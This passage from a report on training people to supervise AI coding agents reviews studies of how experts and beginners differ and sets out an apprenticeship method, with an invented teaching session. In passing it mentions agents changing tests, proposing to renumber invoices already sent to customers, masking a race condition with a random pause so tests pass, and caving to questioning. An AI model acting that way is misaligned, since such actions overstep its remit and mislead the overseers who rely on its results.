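Novices with the last guide scored about as well as the experts, although the margin of error is wide enough that either group could actually be better. These novices scored about half a point higher than novices with the experts' own framework, a statistically significant difference.

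The paper's title claims more than this result supports. Most of the advantage was in caring, where the lead was 0.82 points, and usefulness did not differ significantly. The first step in the model's guide was to acknowledge the pupil's effort, and about 60% of the replies written with it opened with something like "Good try". In the experts' framework, encouragement appeared only as an option in two long menus. So the experiment partly compared a clear checklist with an awkward one, and the experts may have known that children like encouragement.

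Two checks give the model's scoring some support. Eight experienced tutors rated a sample of replies, and their rankings agreed fairly well with the model's (a correlation of 0.71 overall, but 0.54 for usefulness). Grok, another company's model, also scored the novices' replies and produced a similar pattern. But no pupil read the replies, so nobody knows whether the children would have learned more.

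Supervision would be a harder test than tutoring because a supervisor's skill often lies in what they read and decide to leave alone, whereas a tutor's is largely visible in the reply. In a saved session, an hour of careful reading may look the same as an hour away from the desk. A model could still read 50 sessions and propose rules for an expert to confirm or reject, which is much quicker than writing them from scratch. The trainer should run the model more than once, because ten runs of the tutoring prompt gave lists that differed somewhat in wording, order and number of steps.

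Experts can also use an agent to draw out their own knowledge. Weiss (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, suggests writing instructions for a task, noting where the result differs from one's own judgement, and revising the instructions. Each difference points to something the expert hadn't said. Weiss offers no data and warns that structure "both sharpens and dulls your focus", since people become less alert to whatever their instructions leave out.

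### Why an expert's explanation can be wrong

*Telling More Than We Can Know*, a well-known 1977 article by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, gives evidence against trusting people's explanations of their own behaviour. In one study, shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings, which were identical. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it had influenced them when asked. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their behaviour with a plausible theory about why someone would act that way.

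Shoppers choosing between identical stockings have no good reason to give, while an expert reviewing code usually has one. The study is therefore weak evidence that experts' explanations are mostly wrong, but it is better evidence that experts can give a wrong explanation without feeling any doubt. A trainer should trust "I saw that it had changed the test" more than "I stopped it because it had changed the test".

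Developers can also misjudge how well they are doing. In a trial published in July 2025, METR had 16 experienced developers work on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and randomly allowed or barred AI on each task. The developers expected AI to make them 24% faster. Afterwards they believed it had made them 20% faster, but the tasks took them 19% longer with AI.

The slowdown finding is now out of date because it involved tools from early 2025. In a larger follow-up that METR described in February 2026, developers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took an estimated 4% less, though neither result ruled out a small slowdown. METR thought the real gains were probably larger, because many developers kept tasks out of the study that they no longer wanted to do without AI.

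The original error in self-assessment still matters for elicitation. These developers had just finished the work, yet they misjudged their speed, which a clock could measure. Misjudging speed isn't the same as misreporting a cue, but the error is a good reason not to choose experts by how effective they say they are, or to teach a habit because an expert is sure it saves time.

Watching experts instead of asking them doesn't remove the problem, because many different explanations fit any finite set of observations, as Weber and Taneja (2026) point out in *The Digital Apprentice*. Their company builds agents that learn from professionals, so they have no obvious reason to exaggerate the difficulty.

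Suppose an expert sends back three code changes. All three alter the database, run to more than 300 lines and lack new tests. The expert may dislike risky database changes, long diffs or missing tests, and a hundred more examples with all three features wouldn't show which. A language model reading the record couldn't determine the reason either, but it might still confidently give one.

To choose between the explanations, the trainer can look for cases where they predict different decisions. For example, the trainer can show the expert a 20-line database change with good tests, a 400-line page layout change with good tests, and a short layout change without tests. If the expert sends back only the first, the database explanation looks much better than the others. The trainer can also test a rule the expert has stated. If the expert accepts a change that breaks that rule, the trainer can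 ask what made the change acceptable.

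## How beginners supervise differently

The cognitive demands table has a column for beginners' errors, but experts usually fill it in, and they may misremember what it was like to be new. Five studies from 2025 and 2026 looked at beginners directly. Their results are hard to combine because each study defines "beginner" differently.

A person can be new to programming, to the subject of the software, or to supervising an agent. An accountant who has never programmed might notice at once that the invoicing website puts a late invoice in the wrong month, but couldn't find the cause in the diff. A junior developer could read the diff without knowing that accountants go by the printed date. An experienced developer on their first day with an agent may understand both the code and the accounting rule, and still hand over the whole job in one prompt. These people need different training, and only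 the experienced developer needs training in supervision alone.

### Ten juniors and three silent bugs

In the second phase of their study, in summer 2025, Feng and colleagues gave ten junior engineers aged 22 to 24 half an hour to repair the frozen web application their seniors had picked. The juniors worked in Cursor, where they could let the agent change the code or use Ask mode to have it search the code and answer questions.

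The application used React, a library for building web pages, and had three bugs. The first, a misdirected request, was in the service worker, a script that sits between the page and the server. The second made a page redraw endlessly, and the third made a page load twice.

Five of the ten fixed all three bugs, in 13 to 26 minutes. Three fixed the first two, one fixed only the first, and one fixed none. Today's agents would probably do much better on these bugs, so the scores are more out of date than the behaviour that produced them.

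The two weakest results came from juniors who knew little React and relied on the agent to opposite extremes. One, J10, relied on it heavily, compared the experience to "free-falling", and fixed one bug. A senior engineer who later read J10's prompts saw a "prompting spiral", in which J10 kept asking for fixes without reading the answers. The other, J7, was unsure how JavaScript (the language React is written in) worked and mostly asked the agent about concepts. J7 fixed no bugs and said afterwards that they should have relied on the agent a bit more.

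J10 and J7 both seem to have struggled because they had no theory of what was wrong, not because J10 lacked restraint or J7 lacked trust. Without a theory, it is hard to tell whether an agent's answer is useful. J1 already knew React, so knew which places to check, and finished in 15 minutes. J9 had used Cursor with React once before, knew exactly what to ask, and finished in 13 minutes.

Knowledge also affected whether a suspicion was correct. J1 noticed that the agent had added an unnecessary timestamp, while J10 wrongly suspected a problem when the agent disabled the service worker. Both were paying attention, so telling J10 to be more vigilant wouldn't have helped.

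Some failures didn't come from missing knowledge. J3, who used Cursor several times a day at work, stopped after seven minutes with the third bug still there. Clicking through every page once more before stopping wouldn't have required any knowledge of React. Feng and colleagues don't say whether J3 thought the job was finished, but J3 did say that they trusted Cursor more than themselves in unfamiliar code and usually opened Instagram while the agent worked.

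In code they knew well, the juniors sounded much like the seniors. They described giving the agent small jobs, deciding beforehand which files it could touch, and turning down changes too large to review. The clearest difference was in unfamiliar code, where seniors said they asked the agent narrow questions, such as which code path the program takes, or used it to confirm what they already expected. Some also asked for tests that would show a change was harmless.

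Feng and colleagues warn against comparing the two groups directly, because the seniors described their habits from memory and didn't attempt the exercise.

### A fall in confidence

The juniors' average self-rated confidence in coding without AI fell from 3.90 out of 5 before the exercise to 3.30 after it. Six of the ten lowered their rating, including all three who had started at 5.

AI may not have caused this drop in confidence. No group did the exercise without AI, and spending half an hour on someone else's code with three hidden bugs might make anyone less confident.

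The juniors' confidence in their ability to evaluate AI output didn't fall in the same way. Four ratings rose, three fell, and seven of the ten juniors rated themselves 4 afterwards, up from two. Feng and colleagues suggest that the exercise may have made the juniors' view of their ability more realistic. That is possible, but they didn't compare the ratings with how well each junior had judged the agent's work. Half the juniors rated their understanding of the application at only 2 out of 5, so a 4 for evaluating its code seems high.

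### First-year students who rarely saw a problem

In *Beyond Correctness*, Shakiba and Chaffey (2026) studied much less experienced people, 145 first-year software engineering students at the University of Sydney. Over ten weeks in early 2026, the students recorded 962 exchanges with generative AI in journals. They were writing requirements and designing interfaces in a course with little conventional programming, so the study is only indirect evidence about coding agents.

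The students rated the AI's output as perfect 82% of the time. When they found a flaw, they had to describe what they did about it, which produced 172 reported interventions. In 74% of these, the output didn't suit the task, for example because it was too generic or ignored the limits of the project. Only 17% involved something incorrect. (A few involved both, and in 15% the researchers couldn't identify any problem from the student's account.)

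So these beginners did consider whether the output was suitable as well as correct. However, overly generic text is much easier to spot than subtle errors. The small share of correctness problems could mean that the AI made few mistakes or that the students missed them. Nobody independently checked the outputs, so the study doesn't show what the students overlooked. The students also had an incentive to choose "perfect", because any other rating meant more writing.

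In the journals, students brought in outside material, such as documentation, in only eight of the 172 interventions. This is worrying because a student who judges an answer mainly by how it reads will have trouble noticing when a fluent answer is wrong.

In the 149 cases where the researchers could tell what the student did, students edited the output themselves in 51% and changed the prompt in only 28%. They asked the AI to explain in 13% and threw the output away in 7%. These results may not apply to coding, because anyone can edit a paragraph of requirements, but a beginner with broken code may not be able to do anything except prompt again.

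### Prompting again instead of debugging

A survey that did ask about code found more of this. In February 2026, *From Prompting to Verification* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2026) surveyed 162 people who vibe code. A third had no programming background, a third were novices who had done tutorials, coursework or small projects, and a third had professional or academic programming experience.

All three groups broadly agreed that AI-written code was sometimes clean, often flawed, and could hide deeper problems. They differed more in what they did when it broke. The table gives their median answers on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

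| Statement | Non-developers | Novices | Professionals |
|---|---|---|---|
| If there is an error, I prompt again instead of debugging by hand | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| I sometimes give up on debugging because I can't understand the AI's code | 4 | 3 | 2 |

About 45% of the professionals said they always check AI-written code before using it. The most common answer among novices was "often", and the only people who said they never check were non-developers.

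Fawzy and colleagues call this a "perception–action gap", because people at every level know that the code can be bad but only some can do much about it. That seems right, but the gap is smaller than the phrase suggests. Experience level explained only about 5% of the variation in answers about prompting again and 7% in answers about giving up. Novices and professionals didn't differ significantly on either statement, and the three groups didn't differ significantly in how far they trusted code they didn't fully understand. The answers are also people's own accounts of what they do.

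The experience labels were not very reliable. Fawzy and colleagues could match 96 people to an answer they had given four weeks earlier, and 25 of them chose a different experience group the second time.

After a further analysis accounted for how much people vibe coded, how long they had been doing it, and how much they coded without AI, the experience group no longer predicted what people did. Those who coded more without AI re-prompted less and checked more often. Practice at writing code may therefore matter more than being a professional, or people who enjoy writing code may be more willing to read it. The sample was too small to rule out a remaining effect of being a professional.

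### Teachers who could judge the lesson but not the build

A person can know a subject well and still be unable to supervise building software for it. In *Managing Uncertainty in Teacher Vibe Coding*, Lin and Zou (2026) watched 15 trainee teachers, 13 working teachers and 10 expert developers build educational web apps with AI. Each participant had 30 minutes and thought aloud while working. None of the teachers had a programming background.

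The teachers were good at judging whether an app would work in a classroom. One rejected red feedback because it would make children feel they had made an error. Another decided an app was better suited to after-school use because young pupils would lose patience if it responded slowly.

The teachers' technical checks were much less thorough. One teacher made sure that the first question led to the next but didn't try all the wrong answers. Some teachers tried to follow the structure of the code while the AI was building the app, but its complexity often overwhelmed them. Lin and Zou concluded that, for the most part, only the experts supervised construction.

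The experts divided the app into parts and tested each one separately, but they didn't read the code line by line either. Before the AI started building, three of the ten wrote down what would count as success at each stage. Experts also had the AI write automated tests for the paths a user would normally take.

A beginner can learn some of these habits without learning to program. For example, a teacher can write down that a pupil who answers wrongly should get a hint and a second try, and then test whether the app does that. Dividing an app into sensible parts probably takes more technical knowledge.

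Teachers already shared the experts' useful habit of trying the AI on a small piece of specialized work before relying on it. One trainee teacher checked whether it knew the fifth-grade maths curriculum, and an expert had it complete one task first to see whether it could build apps in the programming language Swift.

The comparison isn't entirely fair to the teachers. They had to invent their own apps and all used the same AI platform, while the experts received clear requirements based on the teachers' ideas and used their favourite tools. Defining success is easier when someone else has already worked out what the app should do. Lin and Zou also don't report whether the experts' apps had fewer faults.

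One expert used to concentrate on the parts of the code that looked poor, but AI-written code looks so clean that nothing stands out any more. Beginners should know that tidiness is now much weaker evidence that code is sound, although messy code may still be a bad sign.

### What counts as expertise in 400,000 sessions

The largest comparison is Anthropic's analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by some 235,000 people. Sessions with expert users reached "verified success" more than twice as often as sessions with novices. The implications for training depend on how Anthropic defined "expert" and "verified success".

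Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated each person's expertise on a five-point scale from novice to expert. It considered how precisely the person gave directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and who tended to correct whom. The rating applied only to the task at hand. A senior engineer asking their first question about the programming language Rust would be a beginner. An accountant who had never used Python could be an expert if they knew exactly which accounting rules a Python script had to enforce and caught the case the script got wrong.

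A session counted as a verified success if the model rated the person's goal as achieved and the transcript contained at least one concrete sign of it. These signs included passing tests, saved code changes that matched the work, and the user saying that it had worked.

Novice sessions met this standard 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for sessions rated intermediate or higher. Most of the improvement came between novice and intermediate. Anthropic compared sessions from the same month with the same kind of work, subject and estimated value, so the gap isn't simply due to experts choosing different tasks.

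The definitions of expertise and verified success overlap, which probably exaggerates the gap. Asking Claude to test its work can raise a user's expertise rating, and passing tests can make a success count as verified. A novice with an equally good program who never asked for a test might not be counted as a verified success. The overlap has less effect on the looser measure of at least partial success, which novices reached in 77% of sessions and users rated intermediate or above reached in 91–92%. Novices still failed outright nearly three times as often.

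Novices were also more likely to give up. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 19% of novices' sessions failed without producing any code, compared with 5–7% for everyone else.

Knowing how to program seemed to matter less than knowing the subject. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time and everyone else 29%. Managers did slightly better than software engineers, possibly because they are used to delegating or are more likely to tell Claude when they are satisfied.

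These figures are weak evidence of code quality, because Anthropic couldn't see what happened to the code afterwards. The delete function with no ownership check could count as a verified success, and an accountant would be less likely than a programmer to notice the missing check.

### Where experts are a poor model

Bringing beginners up to the level of experts isn't always enough. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026. About half said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. Yet 61% of these careful reviewers often approved at least one type of agent action, such as reading files that contain passwords or running destructive commands, without looking closely. So did 67% of the other respondents, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

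Knowing about the risks didn't seem to help. Among people who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues controlled for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavier users may both hear about more incidents and face more requests. A lecture about past accidents is therefore unlikely to be enough.

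### Telling the gaps apart

To find out what a learner is missing, a trainer can give them a similar task in a language and subject they know well. If the problem disappears, the learner mainly needs more knowledge. If they still accept the first result that seems to work, they need practice at supervising. This test seems worth doing because Feng's juniors who felt lost in an unfamiliar React application described quite sensible habits for their own code.

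The table sorts the differences by what seems to cause them, although several have more than one cause.

| Main gap | Expert behaviour | Beginner behaviour | Evidence | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervision | Defines success in advance and tests the parts separately | Tries the finished product by hand, mostly when everything goes as expected | Lin and Zou | Fairly weak: 38 people observed, but with different tasks and tools, and the beginners couldn't program |
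| Supervision | Keeps comparing the work with the plan, during the run and afterwards | May stop once the result seems to work | Park and colleagues for experts; one junior in Feng and colleagues | Weak: no direct comparison |
| Supervision and programming | Checks AI-written code consistently | Checks less often, and sometimes never | Fawzy and colleagues | Moderate for non-developers, weak for novice programmers; all self-reported |
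| Programming | Can debug by hand when the agent fails | Prompts again, or gives up because the code makes no sense | Fawzy and colleagues; Feng and colleagues | Moderate for non-developers, weak for novice programmers |
| Programming | In unfamiliar code, asks narrow questions to test an expectation | Relies on the agent too much or avoids it | Feng and colleagues | Weak: ten juniors, and the seniors only described their habits |
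| Subject | Gives precise directions, corrects the agent and recovers from trouble more often | Gives general directions and abandons more sessions | Anthropic | Moderate: very large sample, but an AI model rated both expertise and success |
| No clear gap | Judges whether the result suits its purpose | Often does this too, especially in a familiar subject | Shakiba and Chaffey; Lin and Zou | Weak: the student study had no experts, and nobody scored the judgements |
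| Unknown | Often approves risky actions without close review, even when careful with code | No separate figures for beginners | Wu and colleagues | Moderate for the experts' lapse, none for a difference |

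## How much programming a supervisor must learn first

Some of the beginners' trouble came from not knowing how to program. A training programme can teach programming first, teach supervision from the start, or mix the two. Universities are already trying versions of all three, mostly without comparing them.

### The case for each order

*The Rise of AI-Native Software Engineering* (2026) argues that students should learn programming first. Early courses would restrict AI so that students learn to trace and explain what code does, which would later make them good supervisors. *Teaching Intro AI When the Tools Can Do the Homework* (2026) describes one lecturer's similar sequence. The introductory programming course bars AI, a later course allows it on projects but keeps exams on paper, and the AI course requires students to use it.

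*Rethinking Software Engineering for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) recommends that students work with AI early and continuously, including managing AI "teammates". The best argument for this is that supervision is a separate skill that needs its own practice. Latif, Raihan and colleagues (2026) offer some support in *Why Johnny Can't Vibe*, for which they surveyed 116 professional developers in Bangladesh and observed 14. Developers understood AI-assisted code better when they had written it themselves or when it followed their team's conventions, and seniority made little difference. But these were all working developers, so the study can't show that a complete beginner could skip learning to program.

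A mixed course lets students use AI but requires them to show they understand the result. In *Allowing Generative AI in CS1 with Code Review Interviews* (2026), teaching assistants questioned students about their code every week. Students pasted in more code than the previous year's class, but their written exams showed adequate understanding. The programming part can also be very short. In a pilot described in *Multi-Tier Mentorship with AI-Assisted Development* (2026), high school students learned the logic of page layout from a game before they used AI. They could then tell when the AI's layout differed from their design.

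Nobody knows how long the programming part should last. *Code Is Cheap. Show Me the Talk* (2026), a report on a course that taught a charting library before AI tools, acknowledges this. Students may miss the foundations if AI is introduced too early, but introducing it too late leaves little time to teach them to use it.

### What 52 developers learned with and without AI

Shen and Tamkin's *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026) reports the experiment that people cite most in this debate. The participants were 52 developers who used Python every week but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several jobs at once. More than half had been coding for at least seven years.

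Half the participants, chosen at random, got a chat assistant based on GPT-4o that could see their code and write the complete solution if asked. The others had only the instructions and web search. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to write two small programs, one of which printed a message every second while other functions ran. Shen and Tamkin told both groups to work as fast as they could.

Participants then immediately took a 14-question quiz without AI. It covered concepts, reading code and debugging, but not writing code. The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, a difference of about three-quarters of a standard deviation. (Anthropic, where Tamkin works, gives the averages as 50% for the AI group and 67% for the other group, but 4.15 out of 27 is a gap of about 15 percentage points, not 17.) The groups differed most on debugging and least on reading code.

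The AI group didn't gain much time in return. It finished in about 23 minutes on average, compared with 25 for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. However, everyone with AI finished both programs, while four people without it ran out of time.

Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned more because it ran into more errors. Its median was three errors per person, compared with one in the AI group, and more of its errors involved Trio's central ideas. They used the screen recordings to sort the AI users into six patterns.

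| How people used the AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Started with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
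| Kept asking it to find or fix problems | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |

People who used the first three patterns scored about as well as those without AI, and only the two people in the top row did clearly better. People chose their own pattern, so those who asked for explanations may have been more curious or known more to begin with. The table therefore suggests habits worth trying, but it doesn't prove they work.

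People who typed out the AI's code by hand scored no better than people who pasted it. The benefit of coding without AI probably comes from working out what went wrong, which typing alone doesn't provide.

AI can also improve learning. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial by Contractor and Reyes in which 211 people took a supervised test without AI. Those who had previously had access to an AI assistant scored 0.27 standard deviations higher, and most of the gain remained a week later. The gains were largest among people who had asked the assistant to explain concepts.

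### From learning a library to supervising an agent

Shen and Tamkin tested whether people learned a new library, not whether they could review an agent's diff, stop a run or decide whether to accept a change. The participants could already program, so the result is weak evidence of how much a complete beginner needs to learn. The experiment also lasted only about an hour and used a chat assistant. Shen and Tamkin expect a coding agent to harm learning more, because it requires less from the person.

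In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a variant of tic-tac-toe. Half used an agent that edited their code, and half used a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples. The agent users built better games in less time but did much worse on questions about their own code.

Students who knew more about web programming built better games with the chatbot, but nearly everyone who used the agent did well. In both groups, students who knew more understood their code better. For agent users, programming knowledge therefore mattered much more for understanding the game's code than for getting a working game.

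It is less clear how much of that understanding a supervisor needs. For half the questions, students had to remember which pieces of code were in their program, which a supervisor can look up. For another type, they had to predict how the website would behave if a piece of code changed. That is fairly close to judging a diff, and it was the only type on which the agent users weren't clearly worse.

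*Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts* (Sankaranarayanan, 2026) came closer to testing a supervisor's work. 78 novices had 90 minutes to build a course-enrolment website. One group coded by hand, another used AI freely, and a third had to explain each piece of AI-written code to a second AI model, which blocked the code until the explanation was good enough. Sankaranarayanan then took away the AI and planted a bug that made courses vanish when the page reloaded.

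| Group | Average building time | Fixed the bug within 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| By hand | 88 minutes | 18 of 26 |
| Unrestricted AI | 48 minutes | 6 of 26 |
| AI with required explanations | 65 minutes | 16 of 26 |

This is the best evidence for mixing programming and AI, but the test favoured the explanation group. The second AI kept asking how the code handled "state updates" (changes to the data the page displays), and the planted bug was a faulty state update. A different bug might have produced a smaller gap. The people who coded by hand had met only 42% of the requirements when time ran out, so they probably had less code to search. A working supervisor would also normally have an agent to help with the repair.

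### Knowledge debt

These experiments lasted a few hours at most. In *Agents That Teach* (2026), Mehra, Suri and colleagues at the consulting firm Accenture worry about what happens over years. Programmers call shortcuts in code that somebody will have to fix later "technical debt". The paper calls the equivalent gaps in a developer's understanding "knowledge debt". It grows whenever an agent makes a change that the developer doesn't fully understand, and it becomes a problem when the developer has to fix or extend that code without help.

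They attribute this to agents removing incidental learning. A developer with a puzzling error used to search for it, read several explanations, compare possible fixes and pick up related ideas along the way. Now the developer can paste the error into an agent and get a fix in seconds.

This is plausible, but Mehra and colleagues collected no data of their own. They rely mainly on Shen and Tamkin's experiment and on comparisons such as the effect of GPS on people's sense of direction. They also say that the developers in that experiment who delegated everything learned least, but those who kept asking the AI to debug did worse. And the experiment measured whether people learned something new, not whether they lost a skill they already had.

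*How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) provides some independent evidence that the debt exists. It found developers accepting code before they could explain or maintain it. When that code broke, some asked an agent to fix the bug, then ran tests to check that everything else still worked. The debt matters because agents still fail on plenty of tasks, and a developer who has relied on them for a year will be poorly prepared to take over.

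Mehra and colleagues propose a remedy called SHIELD, a prototype that runs alongside Claude Code. The coding agent records what it changed, why, and which alternatives it considered. SHIELD looks for ideas the developer may not know and queues a question for the developer to answer whenever they like. If the answer reveals a gap, SHIELD offers a short lesson and then another question. For instance, if an agent changes how a program retries a failed payment message, SHIELD might ask why the new version waits longer after each attempt.

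Nobody has tested whether developers learn from SHIELD, and Mehra and colleagues leave user studies for later. Developers can easily ignore its queue because it never interrupts them, especially near a deadline. The system bases its first estimate of what a developer knows on code they wrote without AI, and a newcomer who has always used agents may have no such code.

Something like knowledge debt has already appeared in courses. *Is This Code Mine?* (2026) describes students who used agents to build systems larger than they could have written by hand. The agents also wrote most of the specifications, and students could seldom explain or change the code. *AI Can Do Your Homework. Now What?* (Akbar, Challen and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where the instructor of a 700-student course described assigning an open-ended final project. More students then failed the in-person tests,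 and the instructor thought they had "deluded themselves into thinking they were learning". That is one teacher's interpretation, but both accounts suggest that building a big project with an agent doesn't by itself teach supervision.

### The case for requiring less programming

The opposing view is that supervision depends mostly on design, testing and knowledge of the subject, and that programming matters less as agents improve. The best evidence is Anthropic's analysis of Claude Code sessions, in which knowing the subject seemed to matter more than having a software job. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached at least partial success 89% of the time, compared with 88% for everyone else.

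The same data only partly supports the claim that better agents lower the requirement. Success rates rose for both groups between October 2025 and April 2026, so people without a software background could do more than before. But software workers kept their lead of five percentage points on verified success, the stricter measure, so a programming background seems to have remained just as much of an advantage. Agents have improved a lot since April, so that may have changed.

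Thorgeirsson, Weidmann and Su (2026), in *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency*, found that students who knew more computer science tended to build better applications with AI, even without seeing the code. The 100 students built small web applications by prompting an AI and trying out the result. The quality of their applications correlated with their scores on a computer science test (0.39) and with their essay-writing skill (0.29). When the researchers took general reasoning ability into account, the correlation fell to 0.28 for computer science and to 0.19 for writing, and the writing result could be due to chance.

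The code was hidden, so the students who knew more computer science can't have done better by reading it. Thorgeirsson and colleagues suggest that these students were better at dividing a problem into parts or had more precise words for what they wanted. If so, a course might be able to teach those skills with much less programming. But every participant had already taken an introductory computer science course, so the study can't show how students without one would do.

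The professor who read almost none of his agents' code was already an expert, so his case isn't a good argument for skipping programming either. Davis and colleagues leave open whether non-experts could do the same, and say that much better models might change the expertise required.

### What to require, and how to settle the rest

The evidence supports a modest programming requirement for anyone who approves changes to software that others depend on. Before supervising alone, they should be able to read a short program, predict what it will do and find a fault in it without AI. On the invoicing website, that would mean noticing that the delete function never checks who owns the invoice. They should spend the most time learning to debug, because debugging showed the largest gap in Shen and Tamkin's experiment and they will need it when the agent gets stuck.

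A supervisor should also know the subject well enough to say what a correct result looks like, and be able to divide a job into parts and describe each one clearly. The evidence for these skills is mostly correlational, but they are useful with any agent. They may be enough, without any programming, for a prototype that nobody will rely on.

Little evidence supports making learners memorize syntax or code by hand for a year before they use an agent. A sensible default is to have learners program without AI for a short period, then work with an agent, where they must explain the code they accept. How long the first period should last is a guess.

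To settle the question, researchers would have to assign beginners at random to the three kinds of course, with the same total hours, and then test how well they supervise agents. Everyone would review the same agent sessions, some with planted faults and some without, in unfamiliar code and with their usual AI tools. The researchers would count missed faults and false alarms, and repeat the test six months later with a newer agent.

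Comparing the two courses would take far more people than the existing studies had. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one Shen and Tamkin found, researchers would need about 29 people in each course. For a difference of 0.3 standard deviations, which would still matter to a training programme, they would need about 175 in each. If the people who started with supervision caught as many faults as the others, programmes could safely cut the programming requirement. If they did well only on faults that show up when the program runs, learners would still need to read code.

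## Exercises and apprenticeship for learning to supervise

Whether a course starts with programming or with supervision, its learners eventually have to practise supervising, and they can't learn much of it by watching. Unlike an apprentice tailor, who can see the master cut the cloth, someone watching a supervisor sees a person scroll through a diff, pause for a few seconds and scroll on, but can't see what that person was thinking.

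*Cognitive Apprenticeship*, an article from the American Federation of Teachers, draws the same contrast between crafts, where learners can see the work, and subjects such as reading, where it happens in someone's head and learners can't see it. Allan Collins, John Seely Brown and Susan Newman proposed cognitive apprenticeship in 1989 to address this problem. The expert makes their thinking visible, coaches the learner's attempts and gradually withdraws help.

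### Six teaching methods

Collins, Brown and Newman described six methods. The right-hand column adapts each one to coding agents.

| Method | What the teacher does | With a coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Modelling | Does the task while voicing thoughts that normally stay private | Supervises a live run, saying what they expect next and what they are choosing to ignore |
| Coaching | Watches the learner work and offers hints | Asks during a run, "Which files did you expect it to change?" |
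| Scaffolding | Takes on the parts the learner can't manage yet, then hands them back | Writes the success criteria for the first few jobs, then leaves them to the learner |
| Articulation | Gets the learner to put their reasoning into words | Asks for a reason before each approval or rejection |
| Reflection | Helps the learner compare their approach with an expert's | Replays how both of them handled the same run |
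| Exploration | Lets the learner choose the problem | Has the learner pick a job and decide how much of it to hand over |

Modelling works best when the expert might fail. Alan Schoenfeld, a mathematician whose teaching Collins and colleagues used as an example, invited students to bring him difficult problems and tried to solve them in front of the class, sometimes floundering. The students saw the dead ends that textbook solutions leave out, and learned that getting stuck wasn't a sign of incompetence. An expert demonstrating supervision should likewise use a bug report they haven't seen before, because they make no real decisions in a rehearsed run.

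The order of the exercises matters too. In one tailoring apprenticeship, beginners sewed garments together from ready-cut pieces before they learned to cut cloth, so they already knew how the parts fitted. A learner should probably follow a few whole sessions, from prompt to acceptance, before practising diff-reading on its own. *From Pilots to Practices* (2025), a review of AI in computer science teaching, describes a similar way to withdraw help, in which learners start with complete worked examples, move on to partly finished ones, and then work independently. For supervision, learners could start with a work record that includes the expert's comments, then move on to one that stops just before each of the expert's interventions.

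There is some good evidence for the method, but it comes from other subjects. When schoolchildren learned to revise essays with cue cards, modelling and joint reflection, nearly all of them revised better, and they changed their ideas ten times as often. Supervising an agent is very different from revising a school essay. *From Tool to Teacher* (2026) also notes that the method needs sustained interaction and is difficult to scale.

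### A sample session

In this invented session, an expert and a learner work together for an afternoon. Twice this month, two employees of the same business created invoices on the invoicing website at the same moment, and both invoices got the number 1042. Programmers call this a race condition, because the result depends on which of two operations finishes first.

Before typing anything, the expert says aloud that a good fix would ensure simultaneous requests always get different invoice numbers, and would include a test to demonstrate it. They expect the agent to change one function and add one test. The agent starts by reading the page layout, which the expert says is irrelevant but harmless, and they let it continue. When the agent then proposes to renumber the existing invoices, the expert stops it and explains that the businesses have already sent those invoices to their customers.

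Next, the expert pauses the run every few minutes, and the expert and the learner each write down whether they would step in and what they noticed. They write before they talk so that the learner can't guess the answer from the expert's reaction. The expert also pauses when nothing is wrong, so that a pause doesn't signal a problem. At one such pause, the agent is about to run all the tests. The learner writes "stop, this takes six minutes", and the expert writes "leave it", because they will need the results anyway.

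The agent then presents its fix, and all the tests pass:

```diff
+  await sleep(Math.random() * 500);
   const number = (await lastInvoiceNumber()) + 1;
   await saveInvoice(number, details);
```

A learner might write "accept" for a change that an expert would send back. In *Redefining the Software Engineering Profession for AI* (2026), Russinovich and Hanselman describe a real agent that dealt with a race condition by adding a pause. They point out that a newcomer might think the pause works if the problem no longer appears in tests.

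The expert now hands the learner the keyboard and asks what happens if both requests pause for nearly the same time. The learner works out that each request now waits for a random time of up to half a second, so two requests usually read the last invoice number at different moments. But if reading and saving takes 10 milliseconds, two simultaneous requests will still clash about 4% of the time, so the test would pass in 24 runs out of 25.

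The learner puts this to the agent, which immediately agrees it was wrong. The expert warns the learner not to take this as confirmation, because agents can also abandon correct reasoning when a user questions it. The learner is stuck, so the expert gives a bigger hint by asking whether they could make the bug happen every time.

The learner has the agent remove the random pause and put a fixed one between the other two lines. Both requests now read the same number before either saves an invoice, and the test fails on every run. (A user in Russinovich and Hanselman's article also had an agent add pauses to make a race condition easier to reproduce.) The agent's next fix makes the second request wait until the first has saved its invoice. The test passes even with the pause in place, so the learner removes the pause and accepts the change.

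Finally, the expert withdraws help. The learner supervises a similar job alone, in which two employees record payments on the same invoice and one payment disappears. The expert sits nearby and speaks up only to prevent permanent damage. A third job includes a necessary pause, because the website has to wait between attempts to reach a bank that rejects rapid requests. A learner who rejects that pause has learned that pauses are bad but not why the first one was wrong.

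At the end, the learner retells the last run from memory and compares the account with the work record. Shakiba and Chaffey recommend that students write down what prompted each intervention, why they intervened and how they responded. Three lines per intervention is enough.

In practice, one afternoon is too short to withdraw help properly, and the last part would stretch over several weeks.

### Preceptorship

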